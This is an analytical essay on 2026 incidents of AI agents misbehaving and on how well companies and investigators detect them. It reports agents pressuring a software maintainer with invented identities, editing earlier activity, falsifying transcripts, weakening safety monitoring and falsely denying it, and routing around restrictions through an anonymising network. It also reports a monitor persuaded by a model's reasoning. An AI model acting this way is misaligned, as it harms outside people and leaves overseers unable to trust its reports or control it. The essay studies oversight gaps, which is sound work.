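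The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but left out some that it should have included. In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which dated from January and had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

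The scan caught all four known incidents, which is reassuring, but less so than the size of the search suggests. A scan that catches only 47% of such incidents would still have about a 5% chance of catching all four (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The known incidents also had an obvious sign to search for, because the models had contacted outside systems. The result is much weaker evidence about misbehaviour that never leaves the company's network.

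In two other cases, the delay is known but its cause is less clear. According to Information Age, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, and the Australian government learned of it only in September. Fortune reported in October that Claude had sent a false tip to a police website, and that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it. Delays like these include both the time a company takes to notice a problem and the time it takes to tell anyone, and better monitoring shortens only the first.

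Sometimes there was no monitoring. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, describes an instance from Anthropic's August disclosures in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored and unrestricted.

### The code that a person refused

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in the same month. But AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

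AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, an agent proposed a malicious change to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code, who refused. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name.

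So a person can still stop a capable system that is actively trying to deceive them. But the maintainer was in a much better position than many overseers. They had one proposed change from a stranger, and they could reject it without proving it was malicious. The testers in Anthropic's permission experiment, who mostly approved a dangerous command, faced a long series of requests from a tool they had been using without trouble. The payment-system engineer's situation is closer to the testers'. AISI says the margin was narrow in several cases, and that the outcome depended on human vigilance rather than any technical barrier.

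We also can't infer from one refusal how often maintainers would catch such a change. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but the same agent might have succeeded with a busier or more trusting maintainer.

AISI's own supervision was slower than the maintainer's. The activity began on 25 July, and the institute noticed on 28 July, when a general security alarm detected data leaving through a network that hides the source of traffic. The agent had used that network to get around restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosts the project, and this evasion triggered the alarm. Staff ended every run within about an hour of the alarm. They had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and they acknowledge that they hadn't reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved.

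### Whom were the agents trying to deceive?

The agent in AISI's test was clearly deceptive when it used fake identities and edited messages, but it directed them at the project's maintainers, which is different from hiding from AISI. This distinction also matters in the OpenAI case, where agents put a great deal of work into falsifying records of their own actions.

Within hours of setting up the July message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret string for any task. But they believed an automated grader would read their transcripts and fail them for getting it the wrong way, although OpenAI had never set up such a check. At least a fifth of the agents METR studied showed a clear interest in tampering with those transcripts. Some found a way to make the transcript show one command while they ran another. METR found such false entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts.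 The entries were all small, obvious tests of the method.

Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people. In a typical example of the worst cases, an agent submitted a malicious code change with a misleading description. The agents also discussed the tampering openly in their written reasoning, which they made no apparent effort to disguise.

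This makes a hidden plan against OpenAI's staff less likely, but the tampering can still do harm, because a false transcript misleads anyone who relies on it, including an investigator who never figured in the agent's reasoning. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts. The two findings may cover different runs, since OpenAI was also reviewing earlier training.

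Anthropic found two recurring faults in the models across its four incidents: they were reckless, and they explained away evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt to hide anything. In July the company thought the models simply believed they were in a simulation, but by September it had concluded that it had relied too heavily on what they wrote about their beliefs.

Mythos 5 is the most troubling example. It published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, while repeatedly writing that nothing around it was real. Anthropic reran parts of the incident with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model became more willing to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. When asked afterwards, it was also more willing to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see the answer.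 That is a reason to doubt the model's account, though it doesn't prove that the model knew what it was doing.

Anthropic tested whether its newer safeguards would have caught the incidents. Those that block actions as they happen did well, but a monitor that reviews reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's argument that the harm wasn't real. The monitor would have been wrong whether or not the model meant to persuade anyone. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the earlier reasoning were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. A company could therefore show one monitor the reasoning and another only the actions and their results.

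The most direct action against oversight came later. In October, ABC News reported OpenAI's account of two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the behavior might be harmless persistence taken too far, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

An AI system can weaken a safeguard openly. IT Brief New Zealand describes another OpenAI model that told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was taking steps to get past a scanner. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, so an agent may cross a boundary because it has lost track of it. The company now has a monitor that follows a whole session, instead of judging each action separately, and can pause the work. Forgetting a rule doesn't explain a false denial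 as well, although an agent can also misreport what it did by mistake.

### The investigators couldn't read everything either

METR's investigators themselves had more AI output to review than they could read. Three people had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They relied on AI agents to read most of the material, which took computing that would have cost about $400,000. The agents' analysis alone was well over a thousand pages long.

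GPT-5.6 Sol did most of this reading, and it had also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made errors that the investigators took some time to notice, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Its write-up of the malicious code change with the misleading description didn't make clear that the behaviour was deceptive. A second AI reviewer then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change. The investigators saw no outright lies, but they aren't confident that they would have spotted them.

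This weakens the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people, because an AI reader too biased toward innocent explanations will tend to miss such attempts. The original transcripts still exist, so other people could check samples or repeat the analysis with an unrelated model.

Readers commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong also criticised the investigation's terms. OpenAI set the dates, agreed the list of questions and could remove non-public information. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from what the text points out. It also admits that wanting to keep companies willing to invite investigators affected some of its drafting decisions. The limited dates probably matter more for the question of evasion. METR looked almost entirely at 7 to 13 July, but agents had gained much deeper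 control of OpenAI's systems by 19 July. METR found no sign that agents had erased past records during the first period, but it can't rule out that they did so afterwards.

### Why the record understates evasion

An incident enters the record only if someone notices it, and evasion makes that less likely. Let *s* be the true share of incidents that involve evasion, *d*ₑ the chance of detecting one of those, and *d*ₒ the chance of detecting any other incident. Then:

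share of recorded incidents with evasion = *sd*ₑ / (*sd*ₑ + (1 − *s*)*d*ₒ)

Suppose 40 of every 100 incidents involve evasion, and companies detect 80% of the rest:

| Chance of detecting an evasive incident | Incidents on record | Share of these with evasion |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 40% |
| 40% | 64 | 25% |
| 10% | 52 | 8% |
| 1% | about 48 | 0.8% |

The last row's record, like Anthropic's low block rate, would fit either rare evasion or poor detection, though someone who saw only that record would conclude that evasion is rare. Counting more incidents can't show which explanation is right.

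Evasion that causes obvious damage tends to be discovered, because the victim has its own records and a reason to investigate. Hugging Face discovered the break-in before OpenAI knew its agents were involved. The record of known cases is therefore better evidence against a large number of hidden attacks on other companies than against subtler evasion, such as agents skewing the results of safety research. Nobody outside the company would notice the skewed results, and the staff who relied on them might not either.

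METR offers another reason to doubt that large-scale falsification went unseen in July. If the agents had moved from the crude tests METR found to tampering good enough to leave no trace, there should also have been attempts of middling quality, and METR saw none. This argument is reasonable for agents that learn by trial and error, as these did, but it would be much weaker for a system that could plan the falsification in advance and didn't act until it expected to succeed.

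METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, that agents inside leading AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge. METR didn't report finding one, but the public record would look the same if one had stayed hidden.

METR returned to the question in October, when it reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that Anthropic considers three ways its models could contribute to a catastrophe, including misalignment in high-stakes settings. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk from such misalignment low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited rather than because the safeguards or training were good enough. It also doubted that Anthropic's methods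 would detect a higher risk. The estimate therefore applies only to the models it was made for, and Anthropic would need a new argument for a model capable enough to evade those methods.
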